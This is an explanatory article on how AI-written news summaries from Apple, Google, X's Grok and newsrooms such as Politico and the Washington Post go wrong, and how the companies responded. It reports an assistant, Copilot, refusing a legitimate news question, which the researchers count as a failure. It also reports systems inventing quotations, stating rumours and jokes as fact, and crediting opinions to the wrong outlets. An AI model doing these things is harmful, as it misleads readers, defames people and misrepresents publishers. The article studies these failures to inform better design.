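# AI-generated news summaries: failures in deployed products, their remedies and reader trust

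## What AI news summaries are and how they go wrong

An AI news summary is a short text about current events that a language model writes and a product shows above, beside or in place of the original reporting. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which, then uses those patterns to build new text piece by piece. Apple, Google and the social platform X all showed the public such summaries in 2024. Some news publishers now run them on their own sites, and several web browsers offer them for whatever article is open.

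AI news summaries are meant to save people from reading the original article, which makes mistakes hard to catch. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* that such tools leave users little reason or means to notice an inaccuracy. How a summary goes wrong depends a good deal on how the product generates it.

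### Four kinds of product

A notification summary is a phone feature that condenses several alerts from one app into a single line. If three alerts from a news app are waiting on an iPhone's lock screen, the phone puts one summary of them on top of the stack, as iDownloadBlog's *How to turn off Apple Intelligence Notification Summary on iOS and Mac* describes. The phone can also summarize a single long alert. The owner chooses which apps to include, according to Apple's user guide.

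Apple (2024) built the feature on a model small enough to run on the phone, with about three billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. An adapter adds a modest set of extra parameters for one task. Apple's July 2024 technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, describes how the company trained the adapter. A larger model on Apple's servers wrote practice summaries of emails, messages and notifications, and filters then removed most of them. Some filters were simple rules about length, format and voice. Others were models that looked for harder problems, such as failures of entailment, meaning that the summary did not follow from the text. An entailment filter compares a summary only with its input, so it does not check whether the original alert was true.

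The input is also very short. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated*, written when Apple was testing a revised version in summer 2025, says the basic problem is that the phone shortens an already short alert without access to the app or the linked article. Giving it that access would be technically difficult if Apple wants to keep its focus on privacy. The summary then appears under the publisher's name. At first only a small symbol marked it as Apple's work, and Daring Fireball's *Apple Claims It Will Soon ‘Further Clarify’ Which Notifications Are AI-Generated Summaries* (2025) argued that most users would not know to look for it. In December 2024, for example, an iPhone summary under the name "BBC News" falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering a health insurance executive, had shot himself. Anyone who saw it would reasonably presume that the BBC had reported it.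 The BBC complained to Apple, which suspended summaries for news apps in early 2025 and later restored them. Since iOS 26, the 2025 version of the iPhone's software, summarized news alerts have carried a footer naming Apple Intelligence, according to 9to5Mac. Apple announced a new generation of models in June 2026 but did not say which of them writes notification summaries.

An AI Overview is the AI-written answer that Google places above its search results. Google's guide for website owners describes how the system produces one from a user's question. The model first generates a batch of related searches, a step Google calls query fan-out. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, these searches might cover herbicides, removal without chemicals, and prevention. Google's ordinary ranking systems then fetch pages from its index, its stored record of the web. The system uses those pages to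 write an answer and adds links to pages that support it. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation.

The model therefore works from the question, the retrieved pages and what it learned in training. It has no access to pages outside the index, sites that are not part of Google's AI features, or anything newer than Google's latest copy. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) warns that the wording of a question may also affect the answer in AI Mode, a more conversational version of AI Overviews. For example, asking why an iguana is a good pet may produce a different answer from asking why it isn't. The answer appears as Google's own text, with links to publishers beside or beneath it.

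A trend summary is an AI-written headline and paragraph explaining what a social platform's users are discussing. X launched its version in May 2024 for paying subscribers. Geek News Central (2024), relaying a report by Engadget, said that Grok, the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote the summaries from users' posts. Grok was not given the articles that those posts discussed. Igor Babuschkin of xAI said the team wanted Grok to understand the news "purely from what is posted on X". Gizmodo replied that citing a news story accurately without having read it sounds impossible. A trend summary can name a newspaper only if a user's post mentioned it, and the summary runs as X's own text.

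The remaining method is to shorten one whole article. This gives the model the most text to work from, including the qualifications that a headline leaves out. The browsers Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet do this when a reader asks. A publisher can also summarize its own stories this way and publish the results under its own name, with or without an editor checking them first. The model still has no information from outside the article, so it can't tell whether the story has changed since publication or whether another outlet has contradicted it.

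### Faithfulness, accuracy, grounding and attribution

It helps to separate four qualities of a summary, because a summary can have any one of them and lack the others. People tend to blur them by calling every failure of these products an inaccuracy or a hallucination.

A summary is faithful if it agrees with the text it summarizes, and accurate if it agrees with the facts. Suppose someone posts that the bridge in Harwick, an invented town, has collapsed, when it is still standing. The summary "Harwick bridge collapses" is faithful to the post but inaccurate. Now suppose the local paper reports that engineers are inspecting the bridge, and a model shortens this to "Harwick bridge closed". If the council happens to have closed the bridge ten minutes earlier, the summary is accurate by luck, but it is unfaithful because the closure wasn't in the report.

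Grounding is the degree to which the sources a summary cites support its claims. "The council closed Harwick bridge on Tuesday" may be true, but a link to a page about the bridge's opening in 1962 does nothing to support it. One way to put a number on this is citation recall, the proportion of statements that the accompanying citations fully support. Stanford HAI, an AI research institute at Stanford University, describes a 2023 study that used the measure on four early AI search engines. (Google also uses the word "grounding" for the technique of retrieving pages. A system can retrieve pages and still end up with poor grounding in the sense used here.)

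Attribution means naming who reported something. It fails when a source is missing, wrong or credited with words it did not publish. If the Harwick Gazette quotes an engineer who thinks a bridge is a disgrace, the summary "Gazette calls bridge a disgrace" wrongly attributes the engineer's opinion to the newspaper, even if the link works and the word appears in the article.

Researchers do not all use these terms the same way, which matters when comparing their results. Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist (2025), in *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*, group truth and fidelity to the source under accuracy. Xia and colleagues use "accuracy" to mean faithfulness in the sense above. They compare each sentence of a summary with the article and mark it as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. An unverifiable sentence may well be true, for instance when the model has added a correct date that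 the article did not mention.

Each kind of product is prone to a different failure. A trend summary can report a rumor faithfully and still be entirely false. An AI Overview includes links, so it can fail on grounding if the linked pages don't support its claims. In a notification summary, faithfulness and attribution tend to fail together, because an unfaithful line under a publisher's name also misstates what that publisher reported.

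### The recurring errors

Most of the examples below come from Yezza and colleagues of the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union. In June and July 2025, evaluators at 22 public broadcasters reviewed more than 3,000 answers to news questions from the AI assistants ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. These cases show the kinds of error that occur, but they should not be read as a description of today's products, because assistants answer questions rather than condense alerts and newer models have since come out.

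Dropping a qualifier is probably the easiest error to make when space is short. Willison (2024), in *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, mentions a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu that an iPhone cut to "Netanyahu arrested". The error can be less obvious with numbers. According to one ChatGPT answer, climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. The answer left out a qualifier in its source, that only 29 of the 219 events had enough data to judge, so the finding was really 25 out of 29.

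When an AI product summarises several stories together, it can merge them. Given the alerts "Harwick mayor resigns" and "Man charged over depot fire", a faulty summary might read "Harwick mayor charged over fire". Often the result is merely confusing. heise online reproduces an iPhone's summary of five alerts: "Cannabis smells everywhere; Ozzy Osbourne's influence on heavy metal; smell and age intelligence". A summary can also merge facts within a single story. Gemini described US tariffs on Canada and Mexico as covering "fentanyl-related items", but the cited White House page presented the tariffs as a punishment for failing to act on fentanyl trafficking.

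AI summaries can present jokes as fact. *On Musk, Grok, and the Press*, a 2025 article in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), recounts how X's trend summaries described the basketball player Klay Thompson as vandalizing houses with bricks, apparently because of a joke. Perplexity cited De Speld, a Dutch satirical site, on whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, without indicating that the site was satirical.

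Outdated facts are statements that used to be true. Copilot's answer on NATO listed 30 members and did not count Sweden among them. This matched the 2023 article it cited, but Sweden had joined in 2024, bringing the total to 32. Copilot's answer on bird flu described a vaccine trial in Oxford as under way, based on a BBC page from 2006.

AI summaries usually turn opinion into fact by leaving out who expressed it. Copilot described Donald Trump's tariffs as equivalent to those of US trading partners. This was the White House's account, and several economists had disputed it. In another answer, Copilot said that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history, a claim that came from an interview with a Czech politician.

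Invented details have no source. ChatGPT wrongly listed Shropshire and parts of Dorset as places where poultry had to stay indoors, a claim that was not in the BBC article it cited. Perplexity made up two quotations about a refuse collectors' strike in Birmingham, one from the union and one from the city council, and put one of them under the heading "Key quotes".

Naming the wrong source can do harm even when the claim is correct. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis of wildfire risk that came from a scientist at Imperial College London. Gemini listed SVT, Sweden's public broadcaster, among the critics of Viktor Orbán. SVT's evaluator found this "deeply troubling" because the opinion was not SVT's. Gemini also linked to articles that the Norwegian broadcaster NRK had never published. NRK worried that readers who followed such links on polarizing topics might think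 it had quietly removed a story.

### From ten words to four

Another invented headline, "Minister denies report that Harwick hospital will close in March", is ten words long. Removing "in March" loses the date, and removing "report that" loses almost nothing. The remaining six words, "Minister denies Harwick hospital will close", still have the right meaning. If two more words have to go and the first two are cut, the line becomes "Harwick hospital will close", which is good English and sounds like news, but states as fact what the minister denied.

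An accurate summary, "Minister denies hospital closure", would also have fit in four words, losing only the name of the town. The length limit forces the system to choose what to keep, and it can choose badly. A crude check for words shared with the headline would favor the false version, because all four of its words appear there in the original order, while only three of the accurate version's four do. An entailment test does better, because a denial that the hospital will close does not imply that it will. Apple's technical report describes using such tests to select training examples, which does not guarantee that any particular summary on a phone is accurate.

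Another option is not to summarize. In *AI Summaries*, the designer Mantia (2025) argues that headlines are already shortened articles, and that a phone with room for three lines should show three headlines and cut off the ends. Cut after four words, the Harwick headline reads "Minister denies report that…". That is less informative than a good summary, but unlike the summary "Harwick hospital will close", it is visibly incomplete.

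### Why fluent models still make these errors

A language model can write well and still get the story wrong. Both of the four-word lines above are ordinary English, and a model can produce either one fluently. Training pushes it towards text that resembles good summaries, and many good summaries of hospital stories contain the words "hospital will close". Unless the designers add a separate check, nothing compares the finished sentence with its source or with what happened.

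Small models have further weaknesses. Before the extra training, Apple's phone model tended to answer questions or follow instructions in a text instead of summarizing it, according to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*. Apple added training examples of that kind to address this. It also conceded in 2024 that summaries "occasionally remove important nuance". Testing before release catches common faults much better than rare ones. Apple evaluated 750 responses for each type of summary. A fault that occurs once in a thousand summaries would be missing from nearly half of random samples that size, but would soon appear on a phone that summarizes alerts all day.

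Retrieving pages helps, but probably less than one might expect. Google (2024) argued that AI Overviews generally do not make things up as other products do, because they show only information that top web results back up. It blamed their errors on misread questions or nuances of language and a shortage of good pages on some topics. Google's help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, warns that the feature "can and will make mistakes". Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of an answer comes from the retrieved pages. In Yezza and colleagues' collection, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope in May 2025, after his death, while citing a source that had the correct information. Most likely, the model had learned from years of text in which Francis was pope, and this outweighed the page it had just retrieved.

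Better models should reduce some of these errors. Xia and colleagues examined 90 browser summaries and found that most inaccuracies were imprecise rewordings or background the model had added, and few were wholesale inventions. These errors are less serious than those found in 2025, but browser summaries start from complete articles, the easiest of the four inputs. A stronger model should keep a word like "denies" more reliably. But it cannot recover a fact missing from the alert, and if its only input is a set of false posts, summarizing them more faithfully does not help.

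### Why news is hard

Facts in the news change by the hour, so a summary can be correct when the model writes it and wrong when somebody reads it. In June 2025 Copilot still described two NASA astronauts as "expected to return to Earth in February", months after they had landed. Google has partly dealt with this problem by withholding summaries. In May 2024 it said it aimed not to show AI Overviews for hard news, and by March 2025 its wording was that they "may not appear" for current events or breaking stories. Yezza and colleagues, however, count a refusal to answer a legitimate news question as a failure. Their example is Copilot declining to discuss the case of a Norwegian doctor accused of abusing patients, one of the country's biggest stories at the time.

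Headline writers also assume that readers have been following the story. "Second victim named" makes sense only to someone who knows about the first. Sports headlines are even harder to interpret because they use verbs like "bury", "sink" and "destroy" to describe one team beating another, and jargon like "brick" for a badly missed shot in basketball. A model that has only the alert has to fill in the background from its training, and it may get that background wrong.

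The first hours of a story are also hard to summarize because reports conflict. Police might say four people were injured while a witness says seven and the hospital has not commented. An accurate summary has to say who gave which figure, but compression tends to remove those attributions. The same problem can occur later in a story. A Perplexity answer on Ukraine and NATO combined claims from opposing sides of the war without making clear which side had made which. Early on, there may also be very little reliable text to retrieve, which Google calls a data void, so a rumor or a joke can make up a large share of the model's source material.

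## Trend summaries on X, and Google's search answers and AI headlines

Notification summaries start from an alert that a journalist wrote, whereas the news text that X and Google generate has sometimes been based on material that contained no reporting. X began publishing trend summaries written by Grok in April 2024. Google followed a month later with AI Overviews, and in late 2025 it started using AI to write headlines for Discover, a feed of articles on many Android phones.

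### How Grok took over from the editors

In 2020 Twitter, as X was called until 2023, set up a team of editors to explain why topics were trending and to choose some of the posts that appeared with them, according to Mashable's *Elon Musk's X pushed a fake headline about Iran attacking Israel* (2024). A year later it brought in the news agencies AP and Reuters to help. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and laid off the editors within weeks. In The Wall Street Journal's *Elon Musk Wants His AI Bot to Deliver the News* (2024), Evan Hansen, a former Twitter executive who worked on the explanations, recalls that the company was already testing AI-written ones before the sale but still needed people to check them.

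X brought the explanations back on April 4, 2024, when it began rolling out a new version of Explore, its page of trending topics. Each topic had a headline and a short summary above selected posts, and the headlines also appeared in the sidebar of X's main page. Grok wrote the text, as X had not rehired the editors. About a month later, X formally launched the feature for subscribers under the name "Stories".

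### The Iran headline

One of the headlines on that first day was "Iran Strikes Tel Aviv with Heavy Missiles". Iran had done nothing of the kind, but the story was easy to believe. Earlier that week an Israeli airstrike on Iran's embassy in Syria had killed two generals, and retaliation seemed plausible. (Iran did attack Israel with drones and missiles nine days later.)

Mashable watched the page while it was trending. Accounts with blue check marks, which X gives to paying subscribers, were posting the same copied text about an Iranian attack. X's page displayed many of these posts, along with an unverified video of explosions. X's software seems to have treated the burst of posts as a news story and created a page for it, and Grok then seems to have written the headline and the narrative. Mashable saw the posts and the headline but inferred the steps in between from X's description of the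 feature, and X has not confirmed them.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot turns viral X jokes into fake news* (2024) instead traces the headline to users' speculation about a possible attack. Both explanations may be right, since the page could have drawn on both kinds of post. If the posts were copies, X had failed to recognize spam, whereas if they were speculation, Grok had turned "Iran might strike" into "Iran strikes", dropping the qualifier as happens when a phone shortens an alert.

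Musk told the newsletter Big Technology a few weeks later that Grok sometimes analyzes tens of thousands of posts for a single summary. That many posts protect against a few liars only if people wrote them independently. Suppose the odds of a missile strike start out even, and a post reporting one is 1.5 times as likely to appear if the strike happened as if it didn't. Ten independent posts raise the odds to about 58 to 1, because 1.5 to the tenth power is roughly 58, while ten copies of one post raise them only to 1.5 to 1. A system that counts the copies as independent reports will therefore greatly overestimate the odds. This is most likely to happen with breaking news, because most people posting about a distant event are repeating what they have just read.

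It isn't clear how many people saw the headline. Mashable wrote that X had promoted it to its entire user base, but Quartz reported that the summaries had replaced the trending section for paying users. Mashable also published a screenshot of the headline in the sidebar of Hasan Piker, a popular streamer, though one user's sidebar isn't enough to show which report is right.

In small type under the summary, X warned that "Grok is an early feature and can make mistakes" and told readers to "verify its outputs." But the posts listed just below, the obvious place to check, repeated the false claim. It was a lot to expect someone glancing at a sidebar to verify the headline properly, which meant leaving X to look for a news report that didn't exist.

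### Klay Thompson's bricks

Later that month, the basketball player Klay Thompson missed all ten of his shots in the Golden State Warriors' loss to the Sacramento Kings, which ended the Warriors' playoff hopes. Users posted about Thompson shooting bricks, slang for bad misses. Engadget's *X’s AI bot is so dumb it can’t tell the difference* (2024) reported that the fifth-ranked trending story on X was then that Thompson "has been accused of vandalizing multiple houses with bricks in Sacramento".

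Taking "bricks" literally explains the accusation, but not the rest of the summary. Grok's text also included shattered windows, an investigation by the authorities and a shaken community, along with statements that there were no reports of injuries, that Thompson had yet to issue a statement and that the motive remained unclear. Some of this may have come from users' jokes, but most of it is what a local crime story usually contains, and Grok had probably learned the pattern from real ones. The sentences about what nobody knows yet are especially misleading because readers associate them with careful reporting.

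The same disclaimer, with its instruction to verify, appeared under this story. Basketball fans responded with posts sarcastically confirming the vandalism. There is no sign that Grok used these posts, but the warning had prompted people to produce more of the kind of material that caused the error.

The Decoder describes two other errors by Grok from the same month. After a solar eclipse, Grok turned jokes about the sun's disappearance into a report that the sun's "odd behavior" had surprised experts. After an earthquake in New York, it took a joke that the mayor was sending police into the subway to shoot the earthquake and reported it as news. Few readers would have believed either report. The Iran and Thompson headlines were more dangerous because they were plausible.

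### More false headlines after the launch

X announced the formal launch of its Grok news summaries on May 3, 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s X to Summarize News Events Using Grok AI* (2024) noted that the summaries did not cite any news outlets. Big Technology's *Elon Musk’s Plan For AI News* had earlier reported Musk's promise of improvements, made after its author complained that a summary of a Time story did not link to the story. Musk agreed that Grok needed to do a better job of displaying relevant posts, such as Time's own post linking to the article, but his plan did not include having Grok read the article itself.

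Big Technology suggested that this might give X some distance from the lawsuits AI companies were facing. Eight newspapers had sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement that week. Danielle Coffey, who heads the News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade group, said courts are more inclined to treat commentary as fair use than original work, but she thought using commentary to summarize the original was "a bit too cute by half". Any legal advantage comes with a loss of accuracy, because a system that never opens the article can't check whether a post misrepresents it.

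The errors became more serious in July 2024, after a gunman tried to assassinate Donald Trump at a rally. One Grok headline wrongly reported that Vice President Kamala Harris had been shot. The Wall Street Journal traced it to sarcastic posts about President Biden having earlier confused Harris's name with Trump's. Another headline read "Actor 'Home Alone 2' Shot at Trump Rally?" because users had mentioned Trump's cameo in that film, but the summary did not make clear that the actor was Trump. The mistake that could most easily have harmed an innocent person was a summary that named the wrong man as the gunman and called him a member of antifa, a loose network of people on the far left. The authorities later identified somebody else.

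AllSides, which rates the political bias of news outlets, collected further examples that summer. On August 26, Explore carried a headline that the chief executive of Lowe's, a home-improvement chain, had urged conservatives to shop at its rival Home Depot, based on a doctored screenshot of a television broadcast. In September, a video of Biden briefly wearing a Trump hat led to a headline that Biden had endorsed Trump. Grok could not have caught either error just by reading the posts more carefully, because the errors began outside the text, in a forged image and a misread gesture.

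When a rumor spread that Biden had suffered a medical emergency, the headline presented the emergency as fact, although the summary called the reports "unconfirmed". Anyone who scanned the list of trends without opening the story would have missed the qualifier.

AllSides also recorded that an X headline on July 23 falsely announced Jimmy Carter's death. The headline changed after about an hour, with no note that the earlier version had been wrong. A newspaper would normally publish a correction, which gives readers who saw the mistake a chance to learn of it.

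News does sometimes appear on X first. Users shared videos of the Trump shooting before news outlets had reported it, and Biden announced his withdrawal from the 2024 race in a post on X. The Wall Street Journal acknowledged that Grok summarized some news accurately. Nobody has published a count of the trend summaries X produced in these months, so the error rate can't be calculated. The known errors were also strange enough for someone to save a screenshot. A summary that got a date or a vote total wrong would probably have gone unnoticed.

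Still, the repeated failures suggest the design was at fault. Other companies made different choices at the time. When the Journal asked about the shooting, ChatGPT summarized the attack, linked to the fact-checking site PolitiFact and added that it was "not a real-time news product". Katie Harbath, a former public-policy director at Facebook, told the Journal that breaking news would always need people to provide context while the facts were unknown. But Musk had called Grok's approach "the new model of news" in June, and Columbia Journalism Review reported in early 2025 that he believed Grok's access to posts made X an authoritative source of news.

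### The trend feature in 2026

X has kept the feature despite these errors, and the summaries still rely on posts. X also offers them to outside developers, and the documentation was still online in July 2026. It includes a sample story from November 2025 about a fall in the share price of Nebius, a company that rents out computing power for AI. The sample has a headline, a summary, a one-sentence "hook" and identification numbers for ten related posts. Its disclaimer says that the story is a summary of users' posts and may change, that Grok can make mistakes and that readers should check what it writes.

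The Wall Street Journal quoted the same disclaimer in July 2024, after X had changed it once. In the April version, X called Grok "an early feature" and didn't tell readers where the story came from. In the later version, X tells them that the summary comes from posts, which is more useful because it gives them a reason to doubt it. But the disclaimer still appears below the text, as it did in 2024. Developers receive it as separate data, so an app could presumably show the headline without it.

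The ten posts partly fulfil Musk's promise of better citations, because a developer can look them up. But the sample does not show which post, if any, supports a particular claim in the summary, such as the revenue figure, the net loss or the analysts' average target for the share price. It gives the time of the last update but not the earlier wording, so a reader still could not see that a false headline had been changed.

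Even this example, which X chose to publish, loses accuracy and detail when shortened. According to the summary, analysts give the shares a strong buy rating while "X users see the dip as a buying opportunity". In the hook, "analysts and investors" are calling it "a golden buying chance". The hook attributes the X users' enthusiasm to analysts too, and omits the net loss of $119.6 million. This is a more ordinary attribution error than the story about Thompson, but a reader who owned the shares might well act on it.

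### Google's search answers in May 2024

Google released AI Overviews to the general public in the United States in the same month that X launched Stories. Within days, people were sharing an answer that recommended glue to keep cheese from sliding off a pizza and another that recommended eating at least one small rock a day.

At the end of May, Google published an explanation that attributed the advice about glue to sarcastic forum posts. The advice about rocks came from a satirical article that a maker of geological software had republished on its website. Google said practically nobody had searched for how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, so there were hardly any serious pages on the question. It also complained that many of the screenshots were fake, which is a reasonable warning about this kind of evidence. The evidence for the X headlines is stronger, because Mashable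 saw the Iran page itself and Engadget's reporter took screenshots of the Thompson story.

For the rock answer, Google's system found a page that addressed the question, summarized it faithfully and linked to it. By the definitions used earlier, the answer was well grounded and completely wrong. Google could therefore fairly argue that AI Overviews do not usually invent things, but this is little help to readers, who can't tell from a link to the source whether its writer was serious.

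Google announced several changes in the same post:

- It improved its detection of nonsensical questions, so that they would not produce an AI Overview.
- It limited the use of satire and humor as sources.
- It limited the use of content written by users in answers that could offer misleading advice.
- It added restrictions for questions where AI Overviews had not proved helpful.

The limits on satire and user-written content restrict what goes into an answer. The other two are forms of abstention, which means showing no summary where errors are likely or would be harmful. All of them are sensible responses to the errors people had found, but the limit on user-written content covers only misleading advice, and Google described forums in the same post as a good source of first-hand information. X could hardly adopt a strict version of this limit, because its trend summaries are based on users'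 posts.

It is harder to judge how well the changes worked. Google reported in its post that it had found content policy violations on fewer than one in seven million distinct searches that produced an AI Overview. Those policies cover material such as dangerous or hateful content, so the figure is little help in estimating how many answers were wrong. Outside audits have since measured error rates directly.

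Google pointed to an existing safeguard, its aim of not showing AI Overviews for hard news. This rule was promising because it did not depend on the model improving, and outsiders could hold Google to it. The looser wording of March 2025, that AI Overviews "may not appear", would be true even if they were only occasionally missing from news searches.

The original aim probably no longer holds for Google as a whole in 2026. It plainly does not apply in Discover, where Google now writes both headlines and summaries for topics in the news and calls the result an "AI-powered overview". It is unclear whether the aim still holds in Search, and the looser wording makes that difficult to test.

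### "Steam Machine price revealed"

Google Discover recommends articles from around the web based on each person's interests. It fills the leftmost page of the home screen on many Android phones and the front page of the Google app. According to 9to5Google's *Google Discover makes messy AI headlines a ‘feature’ because they ‘perform well’*, Google was testing AI summaries there by mid-2025 and extended the test to headlines late that year.

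The Verge drew attention to Google's AI headlines in December. Ars Technica had warned in a headline that Valve's Steam Machine, a gaming computer, looked like a console but that readers should not expect a console's price. Google's version, reproduced in The Decoder's *Google AI rewrites news headlines for its Discover feed*, was "Steam Machine price revealed", although the article did not reveal the price.

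Like the invented hospital headline in the first section, this one is four words long and almost entirely connected to the original. The product is right and the article does discuss the price, but "revealed" is new and false. News about a product's price very often includes that word, so one might expect a model that has learned the usual patterns of headlines to add it.

Other headlines left out facts that readers needed to understand the story. The Decoder cites a report that one AMD graphics card had outsold Nvidia's entire RTX 50 series at a popular German retailer. Google shortened this to "AMD GPU tops Nvidia", which omits the retailer and sounds like a claim about the whole market or about performance. Android Authority's *Google is replacing Discover news headlines with laughably awful AI-generated titles* (2025) describes a PC Gamer story about players of the video game Baldur's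 Gate 3 who found a way to build an army of unkillable children. Discover's headline was "BG3 players exploit children", which reads like an accusation of a crime because it omits the words that identify this as a trick in a game.

Google told The Verge that this was a "small UI [user interface] experiment" for some users and that it "changes the placement of existing headlines". That description doesn't seem to fit the examples, since "Steam Machine price revealed" was not Ars Technica's headline. The rewrites also seemed to conflict with Google's own rules for publishers, which reject clickbait in Discover.

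The errors continued after the first complaints. Another AI headline in Discover falsely stated that the United States had reversed a ban on drones. This mistake is more serious than a wrong price because it might lead someone to buy or fly a drone.

### From experiment to feature

By January 2026 Google was calling the headlines a feature rather than an experiment, and it told The Verge that the feature "performs well for user satisfaction". Google also said that each headline "reflects information across a range of sites" and is "not a rewrite of ...".

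This defense has some merit. Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026) agrees that, strictly speaking, Google does not replace the headlines of individual stories. The AI headlines go on what Google calls trending topics, which group articles by several outlets, so a headline summarizing the group needn't match that of any one article.

The trouble is how the topic appears on a phone. The top of the card shows up to three publishers' icons and a line such as "Android Authority +11". The large picture comes from the outlet that Google lists first. The card looks very much like one for an ordinary article, except that it lacks a Follow button. Tapping the headline opens Google's AI summary, tapping the line with the outlet's name opens a list of articles under their real headlines, and tapping the picture opens the first outlet's article.

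Android Authority found no visible AI label in December. In January, 9to5Google found the message "Generated with AI, which can make mistakes", but readers had to tap "See more" in the summary to see it. A reader who taps the picture instead goes to the publisher's article without seeing the message. If the article doesn't deliver what the headline promised, the reader might naturally blame the publisher, whose name and picture appeared with the headline. Android Authority raised this concern, although its articles do not show how often it happens.

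Google's argument about several sources doesn't excuse a false headline either. If none of the grouped articles gives a price, "price revealed" misrepresents all of them. Grouping can also add errors. 9to5Google found a NotebookCheck article about an Anker power bank under a headline about a different product. The system had most likely merged two stories, although a fault in matching headlines to cards would produce the same result.

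9to5Google thought that Google had clearly refined the feature since the test, but still easily found misleading examples. A Tom's Hardware article described someone who canceled an Amazon order for a graphics card and received it anyway. Google's headline was "Free GPU & Amazon Scams", though the article contained nothing about scams. The AI headline for a PCMag article about a Google Home bug was reasonably concise, but it somewhat implied that a fix was available when there was none. As with X, journalists went looking for these examples, mostly in technology news, where they knew the stories well. The examples show that the errors persisted, but they can't be used to estimate how common the errors were.

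User satisfaction is also a poor test of whether the headlines are true. Somebody who reads the false headline "US reverses drone ban" and scrolls on may be satisfied, because they would notice the error only if they opened the article and read far enough. A headline that discourages people from opening the article could therefore score well partly because fewer people check it. Google's statement gave no figures and did not explain how it measured satisfaction, so it is unclear whether accuracy counted.

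### AI headlines in Search results

In March 2026 Google was also testing AI-written headlines in Search. This went further than Discover in one respect, because an ordinary search result represents one page by one publisher. Google therefore could not say that the new headline described a topic across several sites.

Little public information exists about this test. OECD's *Google's AI-Generated Headlines in Search Results Spark Misinformation Concerns*, an entry in an AI incident monitor, relays complaints from publishers and journalists that the headlines could misrepresent their articles. It includes no examples and no outcome, so it doesn't show whether Google kept or dropped the idea.

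The entry is itself AI-generated and labelled as such, and it illustrates the problem. Its opening summary describes the rewritten headlines as "potentially spreading misinformation", which is the safer claim to rely on. A few lines later, the explanation of why this counts as an incident drops "potentially" and states that the use of AI "has directly led to harm".

### Three products compared

| Product | What the AI worked from | Name shown to readers | Company's response |
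|---|---|---|---|
| X's trend summaries | Users' posts | X's own text, with Grok named in fine print | Promised better citations and reworded the disclaimer; no reply to The Wall Street Journal about the false headlines |
| AI Overviews | Web pages, including forums and satire | Google's own text, with links | Published an explanation and restricted some sources and questions |
| Discover headlines | Articles by several publishers | Up to three publishers' icons, with the AI notice under "See more" | Called it a small experiment, then kept it as a feature |

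The source material improves from the top of the table to the bottom. X's system had only posts, some of them jokes or spam, while Discover's had professional articles that were mostly correct. The better sources changed the kind of error more than they removed errors. They protect against rumors and satire, but not against a bad choice of words when a headline has room for only four. With good articles to work from, Google's AI did not announce a missile attack that nobody had reported, but it could still add "revealed" to the headline of a story about an unknown price.

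Discover makes it less clear who wrote the text than Explore or Google's search answers did. Anyone who saw the Thompson story on Explore could tell that it was X's, even without reading the fine print. The glue recipe was visibly Google's, and it embarrassed the company. In Discover, the mistake appears beside a publisher's name and picture, so readers may blame the publisher for words it did not write. That may help explain why Google acted much faster in 2024 than in 2025, although the pizza and rock answers were also much funnier and spread more widely. Apple's notification summaries also put false news under publishers' names, but Apple suspended the feature for news apps after the BBC complained.

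## AI summaries published by newsrooms

A publisher that summarizes its own stories chooses the article, the model and the instructions, and can have an editor check the result before publication. The source is usually reliable, unlike the posts behind X's trend summaries, and the publisher is clearly responsible for any error. Newsroom products are therefore useful for studying the effect of such human review. Politico and The Washington Post published AI text that no editor had read. Bloomberg lets its journalists remove a summary, and several Norwegian newsrooms require someone to read every summary.

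### Politico, The Washington Post and the Los Angeles Times

During the 2024 Democratic National Convention and vice-presidential debate, Politico ran AI-written "Live Summaries" near the top of its homepage. No human edited them, and they bypassed Politico's normal publishing system, according to *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), a press release from the journalists' union, NewsGuild. The release lists factual errors, missing context and breaches of the house style guide. According to Talking Biz News, the union also alleged that one summary used the barred phrase "criminal migrants" and misattributed political actions, and that Politico quietly removed the errors without following its usual correction procedure.

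Politico's contract with its journalists required notice of new AI tools that would substantially affect their jobs, and human oversight of AI used in newsgathering, so their union took the company to arbitration. Politico's deputy editor-in-chief, Joe Schatz, argued that AI can't and shouldn't meet the same ethical standards as journalists, according to Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI*. The arbitrator ruled for the union in November 2025, writing that AI as Politico had used it "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". In May 2026 the company agreed never to revive Live Summaries and to shut down a second tool, which wrote reports for subscribers, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. The case is good evidence that unreviewed summaries went wrong, but it doesn't show how often, because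 the arbitrator was interpreting a contract and the union's releases don't give the number of summaries or errors.

In December 2025 the Washington Post's app began offering "Your Personal Podcast", a spoken news briefing with AI hosts, in which the listener chooses the topics and the length. Before launch, testers rated sample scripts as publishable or not, and between 68% and 84% failed across three rounds, reports Tani (2025) in *‘Iterate through’*. The internal review concluded that further small changes to the prompt were unlikely to help much. The product team recommended going ahead anyway, with a label warning that the tool was a work in progress and could make errors.

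Tani (2025) reports in *Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* that less than 48 hours after the podcasts' release, people at the Post had found misattributed quotations, invented quotations, and passages that presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's own position.

The failure rate depends partly on how the scripts were tested. Testers failed a script whenever they were in doubt, and one bad sentence could presumably fail a whole script. If each sentence independently had a 98% chance of being acceptable, a 60-sentence script would pass only about 30% of the time, while a three-sentence summary would pass 94% of the time. The Post's figures therefore can't be compared with an error rate for bullet points, but they do suggest that a newsroom can avoid many errors by asking the model for less text.

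Personalization makes review harder still, because an editor who could check one summary before ten thousand people see it can't check a separate script for each of them. Corrections are also harder, because a public notice would describe a mistake that most listeners never heard.

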